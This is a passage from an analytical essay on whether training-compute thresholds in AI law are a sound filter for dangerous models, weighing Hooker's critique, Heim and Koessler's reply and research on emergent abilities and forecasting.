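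Without observations, a regulator needs a forecast. Scaling laws forecast loss, and Hooker argues that they have not been shown to work for the specific abilities a regulator cares about. She considers even the loss forecasts weak, because each data point requires training a whole model and researchers often fit their formulas to fewer than a hundred points. Other teams have also had trouble replicating some results under slightly different assumptions. Small errors accumulate over long extrapolations. This is a bigger problem for a legislator, who has to look several orders of magnitude ahead, than for a developer who may only need to know how to divide its budget in the next training run.

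She allows one exception that matters for regulation, which is code generation. It has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved far more erratically. Writing correct programs and breaking into other people's are related skills, though not the same one, so cyberattacks may be easier to anticipate than other dangers on the regulators' lists.

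By mid-2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times the 10^23 operations that US Executive Order 14110 set as its threshold for biological models, and many other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold. Hooker saw no clear difference in risk between these models and earlier ones. This is some evidence that danger does not begin at 10^23 operations. It is weaker evidence against using that number to choose which models to examine first, because any filter will pick out some harmless models.

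The example also shows how much the right threshold depends on the field. Models for code and biology generally need less compute than general language models, while a model that serves many languages needs more, because each additional language takes up some of its capacity. A single threshold may therefore burden a company that serves speakers of many languages and miss one that builds biology models. But separate thresholds are easier to evade. The order's lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

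Supporters should probably concede that nobody has shown danger to begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But a threshold can be useful without marking such a point. Hooker lists speed limits among the fixed thresholds that work, yet nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres per hour. Legislators know that faster cars are more dangerous and choose a compromise between safety and convenience. Hooker thinks fixed thresholds suit quantities that are stable and roughly follow a bell curve, as birth weights do. Stability seems to matter more than the bell curve, since the EU's threshold of 45 million users for online platforms identifies the few giants among thousands of small sites. Compute thresholds lack that stability, because developers get more capability out of 10^25 operations every year, while a car at 50 kilometres per hour stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

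A regulator who doesn't know where danger begins can still have reason to prefer one threshold to another. Suppose she believes that a dangerous ability will first appear somewhere between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, and considers each of the four tenfold steps equally likely. If she sets the threshold at 10^26, there is a 50% chance that danger begins below it. At 10^25 the chance falls to 25%, but she has to examine more models. Her uncertainty is a reason to choose a lower threshold and accept more testing. Hooker's complaint about the missing justification still holds, because outsiders can't judge whether a government has balanced risk against testing sensibly if it never explains how it chose its threshold.

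### Small models that beat large ones

The relevance argument challenges the invented regulator's assumption that more compute at least makes danger more likely. Hooker describes several ways to improve a model without a larger training run. A developer can remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, so that the model learns as much from fewer tokens, or train a small model on answers written by a large one. Users can let the finished model reason step by step, search outside documents or read an entire book before answering. A new design could also completely change the relation between compute and performance, as happened in image recognition around 2012, when developers adopted a type of neural network that made earlier predictions about scale useless.

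Hooker also explains why adding scale may be an inefficient way to improve a model. Small models already learn the common patterns in their training data, so a larger model gains most on rare material, which takes a great deal of compute to learn. This is a good reason to expect methods that use less compute to catch up on ordinary tasks, but it gives less reason to expect the same on dangerous ones. Specialised knowledge of pathogens, for instance, is rare in ordinary text, so the largest models may have an advantage there. Hooker would presumably answer that a user can give a small model the relevant papers to read, which adds nothing to its training compute.

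Her best-known evidence is a pair of models. Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has 180 billion parameters, and she says that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, easily outperforms it. She adds that Aya 23 8B, from her own laboratory, easily outperforms BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers built. These comparisons are by number of parameters, however, and the laws count operations. Developers have been making models smaller but training them for longer, as the newsletter Normal Tech observed, so parameters and compute can come apart. Applying the Commission's shortcut, six times parameters times tokens, to the token counts that the developers published gives:

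| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | about 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute to train. BLOOM also has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it took roughly half as much compute. Ranking two models by parameter count can therefore put them in the wrong order for training compute.

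Hooker's comparison overstates her point, but the point still holds. If Llama 3 8B is indeed the better model, Meta surpassed Falcon seven months after its release with a fifth of the compute. A threshold of 10^24 would then have covered only the weaker model. But both models are well below 10^25, so the comparison doesn't show a model below an actual legal threshold overtaking one above it.

Hooker supports the example with two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked models with downloadable weights. The best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in 2024, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. This is good evidence that small models improved quickly, but weaker evidence about compute, because she again sorts the models by parameters. She also counts every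 larger model that scored below the best small one, and that count would grow simply because people submitted more large models. The leaderboard left out closed models such as GPT-4, which were then at the frontier.

The evidence is also from 2024, before developers had released most of today's reasoning models. Her later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, apparently adds little to it. Dubach (2026), a blogger who follows AI investment, writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that the essay reuses the Falcon and Llama comparison and cites two years of leaderboard submissions as evidence of a wider trend.

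### Other critics

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI policy, added an economic reason to the relevance argument. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares compute thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks differently by size. Banks generally want to grow, so they tend to move towards the stricter rules. AI companies want to use less compute for any given result because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

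Ball concludes that regulators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the rules will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, falling costs will eventually bring much of the industry under rules meant for a few firms. Both problems follow from steady trends in cost and efficiency that a regulator could plan for, so neither depends on capabilities being unpredictable.

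Ball's sequel in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, says that within 18 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. This example is more damaging than Falcon and Llama. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that researchers estimate to have passed 10^25 operations, the European threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need over 200 trillion tokens to reach it, about fourteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B, so these small models were almost certainly far below the threshold. Matching GPT-4 on some benchmarks doesn't mean matching it at everything, but the example suggests that a model above the threshold can have rivals below it within two years.

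The sequel also raises two problems that new methods create for compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1 models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, would probably have fallen outside California's SB 1047, although its drafters meant to cover the next generation of frontier models. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several data centres. A large run would still exceed the legal threshold, because the total number of operations stays the same, but it would be harder to detect. If a cloud company has to identify only customers who use enough compute for a covered model, someone could divide the run among several companies and stay below the limit at each. Ball was unsure whether this would ever work across companies, and he did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to hide their runs this way. He accepted compute thresholds as a reasonable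 short-term way to identify what the four largest companies were about to train.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working draft from January 2025, Caputo argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the outdated belief that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. Companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers thought good training text was running out. Meanwhile, reasoning models were still improving. If pre-training did hit a ceiling, chips would become easier to obtain and many more companies would reach that ceiling. Regulators could then no longer find the important models by watching a few firms with enormous computing budgets.

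Caputo's argument is conditional, since he allows that better data could restore the old pattern and that companies might find new ways to turn compute into progress, such as using it to generate training text. He also thought that the European wording on cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. The Commission's later rules for counting compute partly address this problem.

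Caputo disagrees with Hooker about predictability. He mentions unexpected "emergent" abilities but thinks that companies could forecast the returns to pre-training fairly well, and that this made thresholds workable for a time. He fears losing that predictability. His draft therefore supports her relevance argument but weakens her placement argument, at least for models whose abilities come mainly from pre-training.

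A newer version of the relevance argument depends even more on predictability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small computing budgets will approach the performance of the leaders because each increase in compute improves performance less than the one before. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute, well divided between parameters and tokens, removes about 30% of the loss above the minimum E. If one company always has ten times as much compute as another, the difference between their losses therefore shrinks by about 30% each time both increase their compute tenfold. The paper concludes that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage.

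AI models with similar losses may not have similar capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues cite benchmark data and theoretical models to support the link. But if capabilities jump sharply, a tiny difference in loss could separate a model that can help design a weapon from one that can't. Critics who stress sharp jumps therefore can't easily also argue that similar losses lead to similar capabilities.

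### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raises some relevant challenges, but reply that her essay lacks nuance about the useful features of training compute and the function a threshold should have, and that it doesn't accurately represent existing rules. They are largely right about the rules, as one of her examples shows. She imagines two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training, and objects that a threshold assigns both the same level of risk. Under the AI Act, however, the safeguards each provider needs depend largely on its evaluation results, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

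When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly asked, in remarks quoted by Transformer, whether a threshold should depend on the cost and amount of computation or whether regulators should "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of them. Heim and Koessler consider this a false choice, because regulators are meant to use compute to decide which systems' risks to evaluate first.

Their reply also answers much of the placement argument. A regulator can place an initial filter by looking at existing models, because the filter doesn't have to mark the point where danger begins. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler put frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. On that estimate, a threshold at 10^25 covers those models and their successors, while one at 10^26 covers only the successors. A regulator can justify either number without forecasting any particular ability.

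Heim and Koessler are not entirely consistent about this. In their list of questions for policymakers, they describe a threshold as the value at which models "start to pose these risks", and give 10^26 as an example. Hooker finds no evidence for this kind of claim. Basing a threshold on the frontier avoids the claim, but the number then goes out of date as the frontier moves. Heim and Koessler recommended that the American government check at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed updating. They defended the European threshold of 10^25 on the grounds that it matched the frontier of mid-2024, but it has not changed since the Act entered into force.

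The reply is weaker against the relevance argument. Heim and Koessler expect that compute may gradually become a worse proxy for risk. Their main defence is that improvements after pre-training can make every model better but are unlikely to lift a small model past one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and that some of them work best on large models. Llama 3 8B's success against Falcon is compatible with this, since the difference in compute was only fivefold and Meta also had better data and newer methods. Ball's example is harder to reconcile with it, because the small models probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute. But they came out up to 18 months later, and Heim and Koessler expect the compute needed for a given level of capability to fall over time.

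Compute may identify this year's most capable models fairly well but be a poor guide to whether a model is as capable as the best models of two years ago. The relevance argument is therefore a bigger problem for regulators who want to control known dangers than for those who want to spot new ones.

### Disagreement among researchers

In the position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" on thresholds in the scientific literature and sorts researchers into three camps. Some, including Heim and Koessler, consider compute thresholds desirable if governments design them well. Others, such as Hooker, would avoid them because they consider compute a poor proxy for risk. A third camp, which includes Bommasani himself, opposes using compute alone but thinks it may be viable in combination with measures closer to risk. His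 reading rests on a handful of papers, so it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view.

The camps are closer together than these labels suggest. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile that adjusts every year and would rank models by an index of several measures, which could still include compute. She likes that a count of operations doesn't depend on the hardware. Heim and Koessler want compute only as a first filter, but they would let it alone decide which models are examined more closely. The remaining disagreement is largely about that filter, which Hooker thinks would miss too many dangerous models.

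## Which sense of emergence each argument needs

Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch the largest training runs because AI capabilities are unpredictable. Hooker concludes from unpredictability that regulators have no grounds for choosing a threshold. The two sides may be starting from different facts, because researchers use "emergence", their usual word for surprising capabilities, for several different things. If they are starting from the same fact, at least one of them has drawn the wrong conclusion.

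### How researchers define emergence

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an ant colony, whose behaviour is hard to work out by watching individual ants. In this sense everything a language model can do is emergent, because programmers write only the training procedure and the computer sets the parameters. A regulator can't use this sense to decide which models to examine, since it applies equally to all of them.

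Researchers who study language models usually mean something narrower by emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common definition in academic papers comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly Google researchers. They call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted test scores against training compute and looked for scores that stay close to the level of guessing and then rise steeply.

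Because this definition compares smaller models with larger ones, it presupposes that scale matters. If better training text lets a developer's new model write working programs when its last model of the same size couldn't, that ability isn't emergent by this definition, however much it surprises people.

As CSET points out, the definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability. Professional basketball players can do things they couldn't do at the age of five, but they learned them gradually. Wei and colleagues rule out gradual gains elsewhere in their paper, and they infer unpredictability from the shape of the curve. If all the small models score at chance, someone who extends their trend will predict that the large model will too. This shows that extrapolating from the small models' scores fails, but another forecasting method might work.

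Other authors define emergence as sudden and unpredictable. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, write that performance on a particular task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale", even though loss falls smoothly. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season. CSET says the term is now used for capabilities that "appear suddenly and unpredictably" as models grow, and Hooker defines emergent properties similarly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that emergent abilities appear whether or not anyone trained the model for them.

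Some researchers object to this use of "emergence" altogether. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that a sudden rise or a surprised observer is not enough for emergence in the scientific sense. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the usual definitions ignore what happens inside the model, and gives the example of a world in which people use only large models. Nobody there would have seen small models fail, so nobody would notice that an ability had emerged. A regulator in that world would have just as much reason to worry about a dangerous ability, so the kind of surprise to expect matters more for regulation than which abilities count as emergent.

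### Four kinds of surprise

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Two of them are near opposites, since some authors mean what a model learned from its training data and others mean what nobody trained it to do. For compute thresholds, a slightly different division is more useful:

- A sharp jump is a large rise in a capability over a small range of training compute.
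- An unforecast jump is a rise in a capability that nobody predicted from smaller or earlier models, whether or not it is sharp.
- An untrained ability is one that the developer did not deliberately train for.
- A compute-independent jump is a rise in a capability that comes from something other than more training compute, such as better data or methods.

Any of these can occur without the other three. Suppose a developer trains models to do sums with ten-digit answers. If a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to about 60%. A somewhat larger training run could therefore produce a sharp jump in correct answers. But the developer trained for the ability, the model gained it through compute, and the developer could have forecast the jump from the trend in per-digit accuracy.

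Now suppose the developer trains a series of increasingly large models to translate contracts. The scores rise steadily, but forecasters had expected them to level off two models ago. This rise is unforecast, although gradual, intended and due to compute. Real forecasters make such mistakes too. CSET reports that researchers asked in 2021 to predict how language models would do on certain tasks in 2022 dramatically underestimated them. We can't tell from such an error whether the scores rose sharply or gradually.

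Ganguli and colleagues asked general language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The larger models were more accurate and came close to COMPAS, an algorithm designed for this purpose, but they were also more biased against Black defendants. Nobody had trained the models for this task, yet someone who had measured the smaller ones could have guessed that the larger ones would do better.

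A compute-independent jump can be deliberate. A developer might replace some poor training text with the same amount of carefully checked chemistry and get the improvement it expected. Wei and colleagues describe a real case, though it seems to have been unplanned. On 14 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to chance, while a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM did better. They report that this PaLM took slightly less compute to train, at 2.9 × 10^23 operations compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. They suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons, but no one had tested each difference separately.

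On a chart of scores against compute, one of these two models would lie almost directly above the other. Someone who didn't know that two companies had built them by different methods could easily mistake the gap for a sharp jump. To distinguish a jump caused by scale from a gap caused by different methods, researchers need to compare models that differ in scale and little else.

Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two kinds of "untrained" ability, one for which the training data contained nothing relevant and one that the developer didn't know the data would teach. They see no evidence that the first kind exists, since nobody can yet trace a model's answers back to its training text in enough detail. ChatGPT's plausible (but often illegal) chess moves, for example, are unsurprising when the web is full of chess games. The second kind is enough to matter for regulation, because a company that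 doesn't know its training text contains instructions for making a toxin has no particular reason to test whether its model has learned them.

### Which premise needs which sense

The main premises on each side need different kinds of surprise, and two of them need a kind of surprise to be rare.

| Premise | Side | Sense it needs | What follows for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell before training which models will be dangerous | Supporters | Unforecast jump | Act before there is proof of danger |
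| A model slightly larger than a safe one may be dangerous | Supporters | Sharp jump | Test each new model, even after a small step |
| Developers may overlook dangerous abilities | Supporters | Untrained ability | Test widely, whatever the model's size |
| New dangers appear first in the largest training runs | Supporters | None; compute-independent jumps must be rare or small | Use compute to choose which models to examine |
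| Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous | Critics | Unforecast jump | Any particular number is hard to justify |
| Small models overtake larger ones | Critics | Compute-independent jump | Models below the threshold may be dangerous |
| Better methods bring old capabilities below a fixed threshold | Critics | Compute-independent jump, possibly a forecast one | Revise the number or replace it |
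| Developers with little compute will nearly catch up | Critics | None; sharp jumps must be rare | Compute will matter less over time |

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds both rely on unforecast jumps in capability. They disagree about jumps that don't depend on compute, which must be rare or small for the supporters' argument to work and common and large for the critics'. Heim and Koessler expect compute to become a worse proxy only gradually, which is a fairly confident forecast about AI progress given that they consider capability forecasts unreliable.

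Sharp jumps in capability matter less to the dispute than the attention they get suggests, because a legislator who could forecast a jump could set the threshold just below it. For sharp jumps that nobody forecast, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting how much training compute can increase at each step, for instance to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. Smaller steps would give testers more chances to notice a danger early, but a jump could still happen within a single step.

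Both sides sometimes switch between senses of emergence within an argument. Hooker writes that a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models because the relation between compute and performance is unpredictable, and gives the improvement of small models as the reason. But small models could improve predictably and still become dangerous while staying below a fixed threshold. It could also be impossible to predict what the next large model will do, even if every small model remained harmless.

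Anderljung and colleagues similarly use one term, the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, for both abilities that appear as models grow and improvements made after release. The post-release improvements depend little on compute and make it more likely that a model below the threshold becomes dangerous.

In the examples that Wei and colleagues collected, abilities appeared at between about 9 × 10^19 training operations, for a method of adding eight-digit numbers, and 2.5 × 10^24, for telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This spread of more than four orders of magnitude supports Hooker's claim that no single number marks the point where new abilities begin. But these abilities appeared as models grew, so they are poor evidence that compute doesn't matter. None of the models had reached the European threshold of 10^25, so supporters of the threshold who expect such jumps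 above it are extrapolating.

### Three invented cases

A danger can depend on compute even if no one can predict when it will appear. Someone adding weights to an old rope may have no idea which one will break it, but knows that a heavier load is more likely to. The uncertainty still affects where the threshold should be, just as it affects the load at which a cautious person would stop to inspect the rope. How much it matters depends on the kind of surprise, as three simplified cases show. In the cases where danger depends on compute, the developer uses only as much as it needs to make a dangerous model. This is hardest for the regulator, because a developer that used more might exceed the threshold anyway.

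One case is the earlier example of a regulator who thinks that danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, with each tenfold step equally likely. For a threshold T within this range, the chance of missing the danger is

(log₁₀ T − 24) / 4.

This gives the same 25% for a threshold of 10^25 and 50% for one of 10^26. The regulator doesn't know where danger begins, but she knows that every dangerous model has more compute than every harmless one, so a threshold of 10^24 would miss no dangerous models. The calculation is the same whether the dangerous ability arrives in a sharp jump or gradually reaches a level she considers unacceptable.

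In another case, the regulator knows that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26.5 operations of effective compute, or about 3 × 10^26. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. She doesn't know that gain, and thinks it equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100.

| Efficiency gain | Training compute that makes a model dangerous | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
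|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26.5 | Catches it | Catches it |
| 10 | 10^25.5 | Catches it | Misses it |
| 100 | 10^24.5 | Misses it | Misses it |

The threshold of 10^25 operations misses one third of cases, and the threshold of 10^26 misses two thirds. Lowering it to 10^24 would again catch every case, but only because the largest efficiency gain on the regulator's list is 100. With a thousandfold gain, training would take only 10^23.5 operations, which is below that threshold. If the whole industry shares the gain and outsiders can measure it, she can divide the threshold by that gain every year. If one company has a secret method, she doesn't know what to divide by.

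In the last case, danger is unrelated to compute, so a threshold does no better than picking models at random. If 10 of 100 models exceed the threshold, it catches 10% of the dangerous ones on average. Lowering it to cover 50 models would catch half of them on average, the same as choosing 50 models at random.

Hooker's placement argument is that nobody knows where danger begins, which is the case of an unknown danger level. Her relevance argument is that small models now beat large ones. This would rule out every possible threshold if danger were unrelated to compute. But her evidence is mostly that small models have improved quickly, which better fits the case of unknown efficiency gains. In that case, compute still matters, but any fixed threshold becomes less protective as methods improve.

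### When a filter is informative

A filter gives a regulator information about danger only if dangerous models are likelier than harmless ones to exceed it. In symbols,

P(above the threshold | dangerous) > P(above the threshold | harmless),

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". If the two probabilities are equal, passing the threshold says nothing about danger.

Suppose that 4 of 100 models are dangerous and that 10 exceed the threshold, including 3 of the dangerous ones. Then 75% of dangerous models exceed it, compared with about 7% of harmless ones (7 of 96), and 30% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, compared with 4% of all models. If 10 models still exceed the threshold but only 1 of them is dangerous, it catches 25% of dangerous models and about 9% of harmless ones. The threshold is still informative, but it misses three quarters of the dangerous models.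 Meeting the condition is therefore only a minimum, because a threshold can meet it and still protect the public poorly.

Even in the better version of this example, 7 of the 10 models above the threshold are harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is such an imperfect proxy for risk.

A threshold can also do worse than chance. Suppose again that danger begins at 10^26.5 operations of effective compute. One company trains a model with 10^26 operations and ordinary methods, so its model is harmless. Another uses only 10^24.5 operations, but its methods are a hundred times as efficient, so its model is dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 covers only the harmless model. This would be the general pattern only if the developers with the least compute had by far the best methods. That seems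 unlikely to last, because large companies can copy methods that become known, but it could happen for a while if a small company kept a discovery secret.

### The charge of equivocation and the reply

The charge against both supporters and critics of compute thresholds is that they use "emergence" to mean an unforecast jump when they argue that capabilities are unpredictable, and something else when they draw a conclusion about compute. This shift hides an assumption, which for supporters is that the jumps come with scale and for critics is that they come from something else. Unpredictability alone supports neither side's conclusion.

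The best reply is that real jumps mix these kinds, and that a regulator can't tell which kind she is facing. For example, the gain from asking a model to reason step by step can depend on training compute, even though the technique requires no extra or special training. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected, it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10^23 operations. Answering questions in Persian similarly seemed to need both PaLM's training data and a model of at least 62 billion parameters, so attributing the whole gain to either data or scale would be artificial.

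Experts have also misjudged whether a jump would come from more compute or a new method. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed training a different sort of model of similar size. Google's largest PaLM model later did better than guessing without that change in design, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

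Researchers made the opposite mistake about instruction following. A Google team found that fine-tuning models to follow written instructions helped only at around 68 billion parameters and made small models worse. Another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. These researchers could inspect and retrain their own models. A regulator would have much less access and would have to classify a jump in advance, so it would probably do no better.

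This is a good reason for both Hooker and Anderljung et al. to discuss different surprises together. But it doesn't justify drawing a conclusion about compute from unpredictability, because a regulator who can't tell which kind of jump is coming has to allow for all of them, not just the kind that suits her policy.

In the three invented cases, a threshold of 10^25 catches a dangerous model 75% of the time if the danger level is unknown, 67% if the efficiency gain is unknown, and 10% if danger is unrelated to compute and a tenth of models exceed the threshold. A regulator who considers these cases equally likely has about a 51% chance of catching the model. If she puts 90% on danger being unrelated to compute and 5% on each of the other two, her chance falls to 16%, only slightly better than examining a random tenth of all models.

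## Whether capability jumps follow compute and can be forecast

How well a threshold works depends on how closely danger follows training compute, which the regulator in the invented cases could only guess. Since 2022, researchers have measured how scores on ordinary tests change as developers train larger models. The tests cover skills such as arithmetic, academic knowledge and programming, and few measure a dangerous ability directly. But the results show whether abilities tend to jump as compute grows, and whether anyone can predict the jumps.

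### The jumps of 2022

The best-known results come from models that are now several generations old. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 operations. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute, so a forecast based only on GPT-3 would have placed LaMDA's jump too early.

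MMLU, a set of tests in 57 subjects including history, law and mathematics, shows a similar pattern. Models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with up to about 10^22 operations, and much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully, the score of DeepMind's Gopher jumped at 5 × 10^23, while even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. That comparison is unfair to GPT-3 because the test's designers picked questions specifically to trip up GPT-3 models.

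The charts also contain few models. GPT-3's two largest versions have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger one took about thirteen times as much compute to train. Sums with four or five digits first worked in the larger version, so that ability could have appeared anywhere between the two, suddenly or gradually. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data may lower it.

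### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explained in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) how a smooth improvement could produce such charts. As in the earlier example of ten-digit sums, an answer of L tokens is completely right with probability p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right. With ten tokens, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts that probability from 11% to 35%, and a similar increase in p, from 0.9 to 0.99, lifts it from 35% to 90%.

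The link to compute runs through the loss. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one, so p = e^(−loss), and the chance of ten correct tokens is e^(−10 × loss). Suppose, to take an invented rate, that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens in ten | Answers completely right |
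|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, while the exact score stays near zero for two rows and then climbs. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about 97% of the time, so a researcher would naturally conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

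Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four versions of GPT-3, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored by exact answers, the models jumped. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the jump turned into a smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions. With enough of them, even the smallest models turned out to get some exact answers right, and more than chance would explain. (Errors in neighbouring digits are not really independent, as they acknowledge, but the scores still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.)

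For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results. It found that over 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives a point only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When the researchers rescored LaMDA by how much probability it gave the correct option, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly as they grew, until the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

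This is strong evidence about arithmetic in GPT-3 and fairly good evidence about LaMDA. It is less conclusive about models such as PaLM and Gopher, which outsiders could not query. An article on the work from Stanford HAI, an institute at the authors' university, suggested that the worry about unpredictable emergent abilities could perhaps be set aside. The paper says only that some of the claimed jumps appear to be mirages, and does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

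### Why exact success can still matter

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that many jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

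A finer measure doesn't always remove the jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) scored models on MMLU and on a test of everyday reasoning by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, and still saw performance stay flat and then rise sharply. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they note that the measure a policymaker cares about may be all-or-nothing.

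The formula p^L also applies outside tests. Suppose a criminal follows a model's instructions for a ten-step procedure that fails if any step is wrong. As the model's accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the criminal's chance of success rises from 11% to 90%. Steady improvement in the model therefore produces a jump in danger. Scoring the procedure as all-or-nothing reflects how the harm occurs in this example, so the jump is not an artefact of the scoring.

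How sharp such a jump is depends on whether the attacker can try again. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. Someone breaking into a computer may be able to retry easily and see at once what worked, so even a mediocre model could be dangerous. Each attempt to grow a pathogen may take weeks and expensive materials, so a model that rarely makes mistakes would help much more there.

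### What the scoring debate means for thresholds

If most jumps come from the way tests are scored, surprise is a weaker reason for a compute threshold, because an evaluator could track the gradual improvement underneath and warn the regulator before the exact score rises sharply. But compute is then a better proxy for capability, because additional compute improves the model even while its exact scores stay at zero. This also weakens Hooker's complaint that particular abilities improve erratically.

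Schaeffer and colleagues' argument has two limits. First, they chose their measure of partial success after seeing the jumps, whereas an evaluator has to choose one in advance, as Anderljung and colleagues objected. With hindsight, one can nearly always find a scale on which a rising curve looks smooth. Second, the argument concerns larger and smaller models of the same family. It gives no reason to think that two companies using the same amount of compute will produce equally capable models, which matters a good deal when a law applies the same compute threshold to every company.

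### Forecasting before and after a model gets off the floor

Forecasting is much easier once models can do a task at least some of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how the company used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's scores on programming problems. Snell and colleagues put the range of that forecast at a factor of 1,000 in compute. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, that is about five years' notice. But the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, so OpenAI had a trend to extend.

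Snell and colleagues took on the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. Their method uses the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task brings the jump forward to weaker models, and brings it further forward with more examples. They fine-tuned a small model on varying numbers of examples and recorded the loss at which performance took off each time. They then fitted the formula

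E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pre-training loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples that an ordinary user might put in a prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

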